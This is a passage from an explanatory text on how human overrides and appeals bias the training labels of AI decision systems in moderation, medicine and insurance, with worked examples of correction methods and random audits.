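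The effect is also smaller in some settings. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment, dermatologists classified skin images unaided, then again with the software's advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by about 7%. They may have been harder to sway because they had already committed to an answer.

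A clinician who notices an AI tool's mistake may still let it stand. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool has flagged it as suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks being liable if the tool is right. Accepting the flag is easier, but the log then shows her agreeing with the tool when she doesn't.

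Two changes to the software would make these labels more trustworthy. It could store the clinician's answer before showing her the model's, as the dermatology experiment did, so that the team has a judgement the model didn't influence. It could also hide the model's answer in a small random share of cases, so that the team can compare clinicians' answers with and without it. But clinicians lose useful help when a good model's answer is hidden. In the ear study, the model's help raised junior residents' accuracy from 54.4% to 86.6%, and a hospital could hardly withhold that from real patients. The hospital could run the comparison on stored images instead.

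### Why an appeal reviewer repeats the first mistake

A reviewer who handles an appeal against a removal already knows the model's answer, because a post that stayed up wouldn't be in her queue. Hiding the model's score therefore helps only a little. She may also be reluctant to contradict a decision that the platform has already announced to the user.

The second cause would remain even if the appeal reviewer knew nothing about the first decision. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the second review isn't an independent check, because it relies on the same platform policy, training and tools as the first. The people who labelled the model's original training data followed the same guidelines as the people who hear appeals, so if the guidelines describe a rule wrongly, both groups can make the same mistake.

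Suppose that 300 of the 460 wrong removals that reviewers upheld contained a harmless dialect word that the platform's manual lists as a slur. A second set of equally trained reviewers will uphold those 300 again and catch perhaps 80% of the other 160, or 128 posts. The platform will therefore greatly underestimate how many wrong removals its reviewers uphold. A model retrained on their decisions will misclassify the word with more confidence than before, because reviewers have confirmed its mistakes.

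Expert audits have the same problem if the experts use the same manual. Agarwal and colleagues describe what happens when the model, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way. The audit overstates the model's precision and fewer appeals succeed, and both results can be mistaken for improvement. They suggest using more varied evaluators, test cases designed to expose mistakes, and fresh test sets, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

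### Estimating the true share from the observed one

If a team knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can work back from the verdicts to the true number of wrong removals among the appeals. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test, and they use the Rogan-Gladen formula. Reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong removals they see (their sensitivity) and uphold 90% of the right ones (their specificity). If π is the true share of wrong removals among appeals, the share that reviewers overturn will be

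observed share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the formula:

π = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Reviewers overturned 2,308 of 6,980 appeals, or 33.1%. The estimated share of appealed removals that were wrong is therefore π = (0.331 − 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.33, or 2,300 removals, which matches the true number. Applying the same formula to each group separately gives 2,000 wrong removals for group A and 300 for group B.

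In this example the raw count of 2,308 was already within 0.4% of the correct total, but only because the 468 mistaken reversals happened to nearly cancel the 460 mistaken confirmations. 13% of the rows behind that total are still wrong, which is a good reason not to judge labels by their totals. The formula doesn't identify the wrong rows, and it covers only the removals that someone appealed.

It also depends heavily on the two rates, which many teams would have to guess.

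| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated wrong removals among the appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% (both correct) | 2,300 |
| 80% | 95% | 2,612 |
| 80% | 80% | 1,520 |
| 70% | 90% | 2,683 |
| 90% | 95% | 2,305 |

Guessing specificity ten points too low removes a third of the estimate. The last row uses wrong guesses for both rates but gives almost exactly the true answer, so a plausible result is no evidence that the guesses were good. Some bad guesses are detectable, though. If the team assumes a specificity below 67%, the estimate turns negative, because reviewers would then overturn more than 33.1% of removals by mistake alone.

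### Blind re-review of a sample

The platform can replace the guesses by having experts judge a random sample of appeals again without seeing the earlier verdicts. In a sample of 400, about 132 removals would be wrong and 268 right, which is enough to estimate both rates roughly. The estimate of 2,300 would still have a 95% interval of about 330 either way. The same sample would estimate the share of wrong removals directly with about the same precision, so the formula adds little in the first month. After that, the platform can use the formula to apply the two rates to new appeals, as long as the reviewers and the kinds of case stay much the same.

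Agarwal and colleagues recommend re-judging only granted appeals, to estimate the share that reviewers should have refused. That is enough to prove a minimum number of errors, but wrongly upheld removals also spoil training data, so a team that trains on appeals has to sample the upheld ones too. Experts would find that about 10% of upheld removals were wrong (460 of 4,672). The formula should instead use the share of wrong removals that reviewers uphold on appeal, which is 20% (460 of 2,300).

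Whether the measurement is worth doing depends on the question. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a break-even value, the share of reversals that would have to be mistaken for a conclusion to fail. If the example platform promised that no more than 1% of its removals, or 1,000 posts, would be wrong, then with 2,308 reversals it has broken the promise unless more than 57% of them were mistakes, which few people would believe. If it promised 2%, the break-even value is 13%. The true share of mistaken reversals is 20%, so the reversals alone can't show that the platform missed its target, although 10,000 of its removals were wrong. An average for the whole platform may also hide differences, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against applying it to a particular language or policy without a reason to think the rates are similar.

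In a blind review, the experts should see the policy version that applied and the evidence that the appeal reviewer had, but not the earlier verdict or the model's score. Their queue also needs a good number of posts that the model left up, because if every post had been removed, the experts would know the model's answer.

Second reviewers also need to be more accurate than the people they check. If ordinary reviewers rechecked the 4,672 upheld removals and made independent mistakes at the usual rates, they would overturn 368 of the 460 wrong removals but also 421 of the 4,212 right ones. More than half of the decisions they overturned would have been correct. Rechecking the 2,308 reversals works much better. The second reviewers would confirm 1,472 of the correct reversals and only 47 of the mistaken ones, so about 97% of the reversals that both reviewers agreed on would be right. But the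 platform would lose 368 good labels because the second reviewers would reject that many correct reversals.

### Panels for the hard cases

A majority vote of three ordinary reviewers, each voting separately, can be more accurate than one reviewer's decision. If each is right at the usual rates and their mistakes are independent, the majority overturns 89.6% of the wrong removals and only 2.8% of the right ones. On the example platform, this leaves about 370 wrong labels (239 mistaken confirmations and 131 mistaken reversals), compared with 928 from single reviews. Using three reviewers for every case would take 20,940 reviews instead of 6,980, but the platform can get the same verdicts with about 15,500 by calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree.

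Sending only contentious cases to a panel takes less reviewer time. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Reddit's volunteer moderators that predicts how each member of a team would vote and recommends a panel when it expects them to disagree. Two earlier studies, in which moderators of large subreddits reviewed the same comments, suggest how often that happens. In one, moderators disagreed on 23% of the comments that two of them had labelled. For the other, *Venire* gives 13% in one place and 16% in another. Moderators' labels also differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 26% and 28% of cases in the two studies.

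In a simulation on a public dataset of toxicity ratings, sending about a third of the cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending them all. On a smaller dataset, where paid crowdworkers applied a real rule from r/ChangeMyView, 60% of the cases had to go to a panel to get that result. The number of panel reviews a platform can avoid therefore depends on how well it can predict disagreement, and the second dataset is closer to the real task. Venire also hides earlier votes from each moderator until they have voted, so that the first opinion doesn't sway the others.

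A system like this can't find a mistake that the whole team shares. If every moderator would misjudge the dialect word in the same way, the system will predict agreement, and the post will never reach a panel. A platform that sends only hard cases to panels will also overestimate its reviewers' error rates if it calculates them from those cases alone, so it needs to include some randomly chosen easy cases.

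### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

A majority vote counts a careful reviewer and a careless one equally. The Dawid-Skene method, named after two statisticians, estimates how reliable each one is from the pattern of their disagreements, without an answer key. For appeals it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. For each reviewer, calculate how often she overturned the removals that the guess counts as wrong and upheld those it counts as right. Also calculate the overall share of wrong removals.
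3. Use these rates and the votes to recalculate the probability that each removal was wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the calculation estimates that a third of removals are wrong. It also estimates that one good reviewer has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and that two weak reviewers each have 60% and 70%. On a particular post, the good reviewer votes to overturn and the other two vote to uphold. If the removal was wrong, the chance of those votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it was right, the chance is 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0098. Because right removals are twice as common, the odds that this one was wrong are 0.152 to 0.0196, a probability of about 89%. A majority vote would have upheld the removal, which is probably the wrong label.

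The method needs several reviewers to judge the same cases, which seldom happens in an ordinary appeals process. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns (two rates for each reviewer and the share of wrong removals) but only three independent vote frequencies, so the unknowns can't be determined from the data. With three reviewers, there are seven unknowns and seven frequencies, which is just enough. The method also needs an assumption that most reviewers do better than chance, because the votes would look the same if the correct answer to every case were reversed and each reviewer were as inaccurate as she now seems accurate.

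The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers make mistakes independently. The calculation treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so if two reviewers misread the manual in the same way, it will raise its accuracy estimates for both and lower its estimate for the third, who read it correctly. Cases that are difficult for everyone cause a milder form of this error. Including some cases that carefully chosen experts have already answered would expose both problems, provided that the experts don't share the misreading.

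### Weighting clinicians by capability

Singh and colleagues apply a related idea to overrides. Clinicians usually see different patients, so the researchers can't compare several opinions on the same case. Instead, they compare each clinician with the recommender.

Each clinician gets a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and her choices count in training with the weight

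β(κ) = β₀ + β₁ × κ

The constant β₀ gives even the least capable clinician some influence, and β₁ controls how much skill adds. Singh and colleagues want the weights to prevent suppression bias, their term for the loss of difficult recommendations that Altitude encountered. In their illustration, 35 of 50 clinicians override a correct recommendation to start a heart drug because they have little skill in that area (κ of about 0.2). With equal weights, they outvote the 15 who accept it, and the recommender learns to refer patients to a cardiologist.

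Whether the weights reverse that depends on β₀ and β₁, which Singh and colleagues leave open. Suppose the 15 capable clinicians have a κ of 0.8 and the weights are treated as votes. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the capable group has 12.3 votes and the others 9.8, so the drug wins. With β₀ = 0.3 and β₁ = 0.7, the capable group has 12.9 and the others 15.4, so the correct recommendation is still lost. For these scores, the capable group wins only if β₁ is more than four times β₀.

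Singh and colleagues don't know the values of κ in advance, so they estimate them by alternating between two steps. First they hold the recommender fixed and score each clinician by how well it predicts her choices, with a higher κ for clinicians it predicts better. Then they hold the scores fixed, retrain the recommender with the new weights, and repeat.

Weighting clinicians by their agreement with the recommender is circular, because the recommender then moves closer to the clinicians with more weight. Suppose seven of ten clinicians prefer treatment A, and the other three prefer B, which is better for patients. If all ten start with equal weights, the recommender favours A, the three dissenters appear incapable, and each round strengthens the preference for A. If the three start with much higher weights because of their credentials, the same records can lead the recommender to B. The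 calculation can't show which result is right.

Singh and colleagues recognize this and propose checking the finished recommender against patient outcomes in cases set aside for testing. If the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes, they would reject it and start again with stronger initial assumptions about which clinicians are capable. This helps, but the test can only reject a recommender, and doesn't show which clinicians deserved more weight. The comparison also has to be fair. Doctors may refer their sickest patients to a specialist, and those patients will do worse whoever treats them, so a test that ignored this would count against referral. Singh and colleagues call for methods that adjust for such differences but don't develop them. They add that outcomes go missing when patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere.

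The weights can also do harm when capable clinicians share a bias, a problem Singh and colleagues call amplification bias. Suppose 12 of the 15 capable clinicians in the same group of 50 avoid a useful drug out of habit because they trained at a hospital that does, while the other 3 choose it. Of the 35 remaining clinicians, 25 choose the drug and 10 don't. On a simple count the drug wins by 28 to 22, but with the weights from the heart drug example it loses by 12.6 to 9.5. Experienced clinicians may also treat some groups of patients differently for no medical reason, and the framework has no fairness constraint to stop the recommender from copying them.

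For teams that can't build all this, Singh and colleagues suggest a minimum: weight overrides by a stand-in for skill, such as experience or credentials, and watch whether the recommendations drift towards simpler actions. The ear study suggests that experience can be a poor stand-in. Without help, the three professors were more accurate than the five senior residents (78.7% against 65.0%). With the model's diagnosis in view, they were less accurate (89.7% against 93.8%) and rejected 34% of its conflicting answers, against 16% for the senior residents. Experience protected the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, where many of the suggestions were wrong, but it seems to have made the professors too reluctant to accept a model that was nearly always right. Three professors are too few for a firm conclusion, but a system that gave their overrides extra weight would have favoured the less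 accurate group.

A moderation team that borrowed these weights would have no patient outcomes to check them against. Its nearest equivalent is the blind expert sample. If a platform draws those experts from its own review team, they work from the same manual, so the check would miss the errors that reviewers share.

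## Why uncontested decisions cannot be counted as correct

Checking the reviewers improves the labels on the 6,980 removals that someone appealed. Nobody reviewed the other 93,020 removals on the example platform, and 7,700 of those were wrong. Counting all 93,020 as correct because nobody objected adds about eight times as many bad labels as the reviewers' 928 mistakes.

### Labels that exist only for some cases

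Researchers who want to predict which defendants will miss their court date can observe this only for those a judge released before trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described this as the selective labels problem in 2017. It is worse than ordinary missing data because the judge may have acted on something that isn't in the file. Suppose two defendants have the same charge and record, but one came to the hearing with his employer and the judge released only him. If he turns up for trial, that is poor evidence of whether the jailed man would have. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

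Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem for bail decisions by using the fact that some judges release more people than others. They take the defendants released by the most lenient judge and have the algorithm choose some of them to jail, starting with the riskiest. She also released everyone the algorithm would still release, so their outcomes are known. This works if she sees roughly the same mix of defendants as her colleagues. The method doesn't work on a platform where one model decides every post, because there is no more lenient decision-maker to compare it with.

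*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) puts the problem in one line:

Y = Z × Y*

Let Y* be 1 if a removal was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let Z be 1 if someone examined the case and 0 if nobody did. The value in the log is Y = Z × Y*, so a removal that nobody examined gets a 0 whether it was right or wrong. An engineer who fills the empty cells of the label column with "violates" applies this formula, even if she doesn't mean to.

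The paper gives two conditions under which the examined cases can stand in for the rest. Among cases with the same recorded data, selection must be unrelated to the true answer, and every kind of case must have a real chance of being selected. Appeals break the first condition because people know what they meant by a removed post, and this affects whether they appeal. Suppose the platform's reviewers made no mistakes, and the platform assumed that appealed removals were typical of all removals in the same group. Since 36% of group A's appeals and 22% of group B's concern wrong removals, it would estimate that 27% of all removals were wrong. Adjusting for group helps a little, since ignoring the groups gives 33%, but the true figure is 10%.

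The second condition rarely holds either, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because people always decide some kinds of cases the same way. If child-welfare call workers always decline a certain kind of report, nobody finds out how those families fared. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated such a hotline. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse when it had outcomes only for reports that workers accepted. In nearly every simulation, the best results came from combining the outcomes with the workers' decisions where experts consistently agreed.

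That result doesn't justify treating silence as agreement, because the hotline workers had read each report and made a decision. A user who doesn't appeal may not have opened the notice.

### The same mistake in medical testing

Doctors had the same problem decades earlier, when they evaluated diagnostic tests but confirmed the diagnosis in only some of the patients. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes analysed it in 1983.

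Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. Only a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. Doctors biopsy all 170 people who tested positive but only 83 of the 830 who tested negative. If those 83 are typical of the 830, two of them have the disease.

| How the hospital treats people without a biopsy | Share of sick people the test finds | Share of healthy people the test clears |
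|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 98% | 47% |
| Counts them as healthy | 98% | 90% |
| Assumes they resemble the 83 who had one | 80% | 90% |
| True figures | 80% | 90% |

Counting unexamined people as healthy hides 18 of the 20 cases that the test missed and makes an ordinary test look excellent. Counting uncontested decisions as correct can hide a model's errors in the same way.

The third row of the table shows Begg and Greenes's correction, in which the hospital multiplies the results for the 83 by ten, so the two missed cases become 20. This gives the right answer here because the doctors chose the 83 without regard to anything else that pointed to the disease. If they had picked people with symptoms and found ten cases among the 83, the same correction would have given 100 missed cases and a detection rate of 44%. Appeals resemble this second situation, since people with the strongest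 grounds are the most likely to appeal.

### Who contests

Some of the best public figures on how often people appeal come from American health insurance. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own insurance for older people, require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of these requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

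About 380,000 denials were overturned on appeal, and 3.6 million were never appealed. An insurer that counted every unappealed denial as correct would conclude that about 9% of its denials were wrong, while one that assumed unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones would conclude that 81% were. If every appeal was decided correctly and nothing is assumed about the rest, the share could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Even 9% may overstate model errors because, as KFF notes, some of the original requests may have lacked documents.

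Differences in how often people appeal can also reverse a ranking. KFF gives figures for three kinds of service in the government's own Medicare plan in 2022. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
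| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Equipment has the highest share of appealed denials overturned but the lowest share of all denials overturned. Perhaps its denials are usually right and only people with overwhelming cases appeal, or perhaps patients give up on a wheelchair more easily than on a regular ambulance ride. The table fits both explanations, which would call for opposite changes to a model.

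The overturn rate also depends on the rules for appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. These insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately run Medicaid plans (Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% isn't necessarily a fall from 80.7%, since it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors have suggested that this prompts insurers to review the first appeal more carefully, which would raise the overturn rate even if the original decisions were no different. Insurers must publish the percentage but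 not the number of appeals, so a reported 0% may mean that nobody appealed.

All these appeals concern denials. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and a patient has no reason to appeal an approval, even for a scan she didn't need. Appeals therefore give an insurer many examples of wrongful denials to train on, but none of wrongful approvals.

### Appeals against social media platforms

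The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decisions through the platform's own complaints process. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions this way and platforms have reversed 30% of them. Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform in 52% of the cases they closed. Agarwal and colleagues treat the 52% as evidence about decisions that platforms had wrongly upheld, but add that the caseload is small and the people who bring disputes are self-selected.

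The law also lets someone who reported a post appeal when the platform leaves it up, but such appeals may yield almost no corrections. *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 153 of them. The company found that 144 didn't challenge a decision on an earlier report, rejected eight and approved one. Its *Report Appeals* lists 161, of which 159 were invalid and none succeeded. A dataset built from both sets would contain one correction.

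People do complain about posts left up when they have an effective way to do it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the independent bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. Of its 12,400 eligible disputes, 39% asked a platform to remove something, 16% to restore the user's own content, and 44% to restore an account. Where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 63% of the cases about posts left up and 52% of those about removals.

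These disputes give a better view of missed violations, but they mostly concern hate speech, which accounts for 1,433 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed decisions about posts left up. Fraud accounts for 45 and nudity for 18. Organisations file disputes as well as individuals, and the centre credits "strong engagement from user groups" for its busiest month. A model trained on the results would improve mainly on the subjects that organised complainants care about.

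The centre also made 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions by default, because the platform never sent the content. If an engineer stored those as overturned decisions, the overturn rate would rise from 59% to 88%.

Unlike moderation appeals, payment disputes reveal the fraud a model missed, because cardholders dispute charges that went through. A customer whose honest payment is blocked will probably use another card without reporting it. Silence is better evidence of a correct decision here than in moderation, at least for payments that went through long enough ago for a dispute to have arrived, because a cardholder who ignores a fraudulent charge loses money. In hospitals, doctors can override only the warnings the software gives, so overrides don't reveal the ones it missed.

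### What counting silence does to the example

Suppose the example platform labels every removal "violates" unless a reviewer overturned it. Of the 10,000 wrong removals, 8,160 then have the wrong label (7,700 that nobody appealed and 460 that reviewers upheld). Reviewers also overturned 468 correct removals by mistake, which brings the total to 8,628 wrong labels. Using the model's own decisions as labels would have produced 10,000, so reviewing 6,980 appeals reduced the number of wrong labels by about 14%.

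Most of the remaining wrong labels are in group B, where 5,760 of the 6,000 wrong removals (96%) keep the wrong label, compared with 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) in group A.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 35.0% | 25.2% | 33.1% |
| Overturned, as a share of all removals | 4.9% | 0.58% | 2.3% |
| Actually wrong, among uncontested removals | 5.8% | 9.7% | 8.3% |
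| Actually wrong, among all removals | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The platform can calculate only the first two rows. The error rate is 33% or 2.3%, depending on the denominator, and both measures make the model look worse for group A. The third row shows that a missing appeal is some evidence that a removal was correct. In group A, it lowers the chance that the removal was wrong from 10% to 5.8%, because authors there often appeal when they have a good case. In group B, it lowers the chance only to 9.7%, so it is almost no evidence.

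A model trained on these labels would learn that 95.1% of the posts removed from group A broke the rules, compared with 99.4% of those from group B. If it can recognise the groups by dialect or language, it will score a borderline post from group B higher than an equally harmless one from group A. If it could recognise only a post's group and removed posts that scored above 97%, it would leave up all of group A's posts and remove all of group B's.

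Leaving out the uncontested removals doesn't solve this. Of the 6,980 remaining rows, 80% come from group A, which has only 40% of the removals, and a third are labeled "does not violate". A model trained only on these rows would greatly underestimate how likely the kinds of post it removes are to violate the policy.

### Treating silence as unknown

A more careful team could treat an uncontested removal as a case whose answer is unknown. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled data, and Elkan and Noto published a simple and influential method for it in 2008. For appeals, a "positive" is a wrong removal. The removals that reviewers rightly overturned are the known positives, and all the others, right or wrong, are unlabelled. (To give the method its best chance, suppose that the platform has somehow set aside the 468 false overturns.)

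Elkan and Noto assume that every positive has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever its features x. In that case

P(labelled | x) = c × P(wrong | x)

and the method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish labelled cases from unlabelled ones, which gives P(labelled | x).
2. Estimate c.
3. Divide the classifier's output by c to get P(wrong | x).

On the example platform, 1,840 of the 10,000 wrong removals have a label, so c is 18.4%. Reviewers rightly overturned 4% of all removals in group A (1,600 of 40,000) and 0.4% in group B (240 of 60,000). Dividing both rates by c gives estimated error rates of 21.7% for A and 2.2% for B. Their weighted average is 10%, which matches the true overall rate, so a team that checked only the total would see no problem. But the estimates still differ tenfold between the groups, when the true error rate is 10% in both.

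A wrong removal actually has a 40% chance of being labelled in group A (1,600 of 4,000) and a 4% chance in group B (240 of 6,000). Dividing each group's rate of labelled errors by its chance gives a true error rate of 10% for both. The platform can't calculate these chances, though, because it would need the number of wrong removals in each group, which is what it is trying to find. Group B's 0.4% rate of labelled errors could come from a 10% error rate with 4% of the errors labelled, or from a 1% error rate with 40% of them labelled. Both would produce the same log, so a million more removals wouldn't help to tell them apart.

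Even the pooled 18.4% would be hard to estimate in practice. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over known positives held out of training, which is correct if the features leave no doubt that those cases are positive. If the author's group is the only feature, the average is 3.5%, and the estimated error rate for group A is an impossible 113%. More informative features would bring the estimate closer to the truth, but many wrong removals happen because the features don't settle whether the post broke a rule.

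Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. A platform could estimate its wrong removals the same way, using appeals as one catch and errors found some other way as the other. Agarwal and colleagues reject this for moderation because an obviously wrong removal is likely to turn up in both. Suppose a second source finds the same shares of wrong removals as appeals do, 40% in group A and 4% in group B, and does so independently of appeals within each group. Each source has 1,840 errors, and about 650 appear in both. The standard formula gives 1,840 × 1,840 ÷ 650, or about 5,200 wrong removals, roughly half the true number.

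### What appeals can prove

These methods all try to estimate the total, which requires knowing how people who appeal differ from those who don't. Agarwal and colleagues instead look for a minimum, which does not require this knowledge. The formula from the worked example, F ≥ (1 − ε) × R, holds regardless of who appeals.

For example, a platform might remove a million posts, having promised that no more than 3% of its removals would be wrong, and then reverse 47,000 of them on appeal. The promise allows only 30,000 wrong removals. To defend its record, the platform would have to argue that at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were themselves mistakes.

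The check can also give an early warning, because the number of reversals can only grow. This platform would pass 30,000 reversals after about 64% of its eventual 47,000 had arrived. A platform with an eventual total of 150,000 would pass 30,000 after 20% had arrived.

On the example platform, the bound shows that at least 1.84% of removals were wrong. If the platform had also promised to wrongly remove no more than 3%, the pooled figures would not reveal a violation, because reviewers overturned only 2.3% of removals, even though the true error rate is more than three times the limit. Checking the groups separately reveals the violation in group A, where reviewers overturned 4.9%. That exceeds the limit unless more than 39% of the reversals were mistakes, and only 18% were. In group B, reviewers overturned 0.58%, so the check can't detect a problem of the same size. Agarwal and colleagues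 acknowledge that the check gives less protection to people who appeal less, and they warn against presenting the results as evidence of fairness.

If too few removals are reversed to raise an alarm, that does not prove the uncontested removals were correct. One proposal is to report such a result as "no contradiction detected", and to call the check uninformative where it could never have raised an alarm. For instance, if users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed a limit of 3% of all removals. A platform can also avoid an alarm by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrong removals.

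Comparing the reversals with an audit doesn't fix the check. Suppose the platform has experts judge a random sample of removals, calculates the highest plausible number of wrong ones, and raises an alarm if the reversals exceed it. Agarwal and colleagues built this version first and then proved that it doesn't measure quality. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrong removals, so the alarm can go off only if the audit's upper limit is too low or the reversals have been miscounted. If wrong removals on the example platform doubled to 20,000, the audit's limit would rise to a little over 20,000 and genuine reversals to about 3,700, so the alarm wouldn't go off.

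In insurance the bound is easier to dispute. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 9.3% of their 2024 denials on appeal. If new documents explained more than 46% of those reversals, which is quite possible, the bound would no longer prove that the error rate exceeded a promised maximum of 5%.

Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar limit for violations that a platform misses. Each post that the platform left up and later removed after a confirmed report counts as a miss, provided that the evidence and the rules hadn't changed. With a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall can't be higher than 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%. This assumes, in the platform's favor, that every removal was right. The platform has to count the violating posts it removed by every route, because leaving some out would make recall look worse than it is.

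These bounds are useful for monitoring because a platform can compute them from counts it already has, and they can reveal a serious failure early. They can't supply training labels, since a minimum number of errors doesn't identify which removals were wrong. Even if the example platform knew that exactly 7,700 of its 93,020 uncontested removals were wrong, changing the labels on 7,700 of them at random would correct about 640 labels and make about 7,060 correct ones wrong. To label the posts properly, someone has to review them, starting with a random sample.

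## Sampling uncontested and blocked cases at random

In a random audit, experts judge cases drawn by chance, whether or not anyone contested them. Selection doesn't depend on who the author is or how strongly she feels, so the sample differs from the other cases only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. A random audit therefore meets both conditions from *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* by design, because selection doesn't depend on the true answer and every case has a real chance of being selected.

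An audit works when a reviewer can determine the correct label by looking at the case again, as with a removed post. A second review can't show whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so a payment company that wants that label has to let a few such payments through and wait for the outcome.

### Auditing the removals that nobody appealed

On the example platform, nobody appealed 34,400 removals in group A and 58,620 in group B. Suppose experts audit 1,000 from each group. On average they will find about 58 wrong removals in group A and 97 in group B. Each audited removal in group A stands for 34.4 removals (34,400 ÷ 1,000) and each one in group B stands for 58.62, so the estimated number of wrong removals is

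58 × 34.4 + 97 × 58.62 ≈ 7,700

Without the weights, the platform would apply the 7.75% error rate from its audits (155 errors in 2,000) to all 93,020 removals and estimate about 7,200 errors. That is too low because group A makes up half of the sample but only 37% of the removals.

A different random sample would give a slightly different answer. The standard error for each group is the group's size × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of wrong removals and n is the number of cases audited. It is about 255 for group A and 549 for group B. The standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 600, so roughly 95% of such samples would give an estimate between 6,500 and 8,900.

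Adding the 2,300 wrong removals among the appeals brings the total to about 10,000, with about 4,000 in group A and 6,000 in group B. The model's error rate is therefore about 10% in both groups, although it had looked eight times worse for group A in the appeals alone.

This assumes the auditors make no mistakes. If they erred as often as the ordinary reviewers, they would estimate about 14,700 unappealed errors, so the platform needs its best experts as auditors.

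The usual formula for the confidence interval also fails when errors are rare. Agarwal and colleagues warn that it gives too narrow an interval when about 99% of decisions are right and the sample is of moderate size. For one error in 100 audited cases, it gives −1% to 3%, while an exact calculation gives 0.03% to 5.4%.

Software should select removals at random as they happen and store the probability of selection with each record. Staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose the interesting ones, which makes that probability unknown. Because a removal may be appealed months after it is selected, the platform can sort the audited cases into appealed and unappealed ones once the appeal deadline has passed. Meanwhile, it should restore wrongly removed posts immediately and record that the audit, not an appeal, led to the restoration.

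### Splitting the audit budget

A platform can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits by dividing them well among groups of cases. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, gives each group audits in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its answers, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains. For a yes-or-no question, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of "yes" answers. It is largest when half the answers are "yes" and zero when all of them are the same. A team that knew every case in a group had the same answer would need to audit only one.

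| Split of 2,000 audits | Group A | Group B | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 605 |
| By size | 740 | 1,260 | 572 |
| Neyman | 633 | 1,367 | 568 |

The gain is small here because the two groups have a similar spread. The equal split gives the most precise estimate of group A's error rate, so a platform that has to report on each group separately may prefer it.

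The model's score is a more useful way to divide the audit budget. Suppose 20,000 of the unappealed removals scored just above the threshold and 5,000 of them were wrong, while the other 73,020 scored higher and only 2,700 were wrong. Neyman allocation gives the removals near the threshold 39% of the audits, though they are only 22% of the total. The standard error falls to about 500. A simple random sample would need about 2,600 audits to reach the same standard error.

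Real gains may be smaller. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that unequal sampling rates can cut human reviews by up to 12.9% when a model predicts human ratings well for half of the items and badly for the rest. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), scores helped only when they tracked how much the human answers varied. On one dataset, one model's scores lowered the squared error by 3% and another's lowered it by 7%.

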